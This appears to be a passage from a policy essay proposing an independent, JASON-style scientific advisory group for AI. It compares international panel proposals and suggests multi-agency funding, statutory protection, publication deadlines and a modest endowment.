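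An AI group that worked only for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would probably overlook some of AI's wider harms, because those agencies ask about security. In its 2017 report for the Pentagon, JASON set aside many public worries about AI as irrelevant to its question. Its example was soldiers losing their jobs to machines, which it counted as a benefit to the military rather than a social harm. When the health department asked about AI the same year, JASON considered privacy and unequal access, so its members could think about wider harms when a sponsor wanted them to.

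Secrecy would also make the group's mistakes harder to find. Both 2017 reports are public, so anyone can now see what JASON got wrong about AGI, but outsiders can't check the 2023 study for mistakes.

The group could use secret evidence without all of its members working in secret. Most could write unclassified reports on testing methods, while a smaller number with clearances checked whether any classified information changed their conclusions. The public would still have to trust the cleared members, but only about that check. The group could also recruit good researchers who can't get a clearance, including many from other countries.

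### Published proposals

Most published proposals follow models other than JASON. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for an international body to assess the scientific evidence about AI safety for policymakers and the public. The idea was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The proposal's seven authors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running an AI company. They knew the technology well but had an interest in how such a panel would judge it.

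The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) designed its panel for the United Nations. A council of 40 countries would oversee a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups. The UN secretary-general would propose a list of committee members from open nominations for the council to approve. This process would give the panel more legitimacy abroad than a self-selecting American group, but would also let governments block critics. Each working group would report twice a year, which is faster than JASON. However, a panel that answers to 40 countries can't expect the United States to show it classified test results.

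The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a plan to add independent assessment to the classified testing that President Trump ordered in June, and to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to advanced models. Government agencies currently handle both the testing and the selection internally. The plan addresses a real gap, and a JASON-like group could be one way to fill it, provided the agencies did not choose the assessors.

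### Fixing JASON's weaknesses

JASON nearly closed in 2002 and 2019 because one office controlled the contract that every other agency used. Several agencies should therefore fund an AI group, and at least two should hold contracts that others can use. The NNSA, the National Science Foundation and the health department all have reasons to ask about AI, and would ask different questions. Civilian sponsors can also be more open, as the National Science Foundation was when it published JASON's 2024 study on its own website. Having several sponsors would help less if the White House decided to end the group, because they all answer to the president.

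Congress could write the arrangement into law, as it did for JASON in section 222 after the 2019 cancellation. Unlike section 222, a law for an AI group should provide money and set a minimum amount of work. It should also require six months' notice before an agency ends a contract, so that other customers have time to act. If Congress created the group, the group would probably become a formal advisory committee unless the law exempted it. Congress could avoid this by telling an agency to hire an existing group.

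The European Union has also taken a legal route, with a regulation for its own scientific panel of independent AI experts. The law guarantees that the panel exists, but its effectiveness depends on the detailed rules. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute welcomed the panel as a crucial oversight mechanism but called for those rules to be stronger.

The NNSA's delay in releasing the 2026 plutonium summary showed that publication needs a deadline. The members of an AI group could write a summary of every study and give the sponsor 90 days to remove classified or dangerous details. The group could then publish the rest without permission. Sponsors might ask fewer embarrassing questions under this rule, but it still seems worthwhile for AI, because the public uses many of the same models as the government and has few other ways to learn about their faults.

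The group should also choose some questions itself, because sponsors narrowed JASON's nuclear studies in 1994 and 2019 through the wording of their questions. Four Jasons showed the value of choosing freely in 1966, when they decided to study nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Two such studies a year at JASON's usual price would cost about $1 million. An agency could still refuse to supply evidence for a study it disliked, so the law would have to give the group the same access to evidence for these studies as for those that sponsors request.

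An endowment could pay for them. A fund that spends 4 percent of its value each year would need $25 million to produce $1 million a year, and roughly $212 million to pay for everything JASON does, at about $8.5 million a year. The smaller fund is better, because a group that never needed a customer might gradually stop working on questions whose answers officials can use. The smaller fund could also keep the group together for a few months if a contract lapsed.

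Finding a suitable donor may be harder than raising $25 million. Much of the private money interested in AI safety comes from people who made their money in the technology industry, and some of them still own shares in AI companies. The group could accept only cash, publish the names of its donors and give them no say over members or questions. Even so, many donors would be better than one, for the same reason that JASON needed more than one agency to hold its contract.
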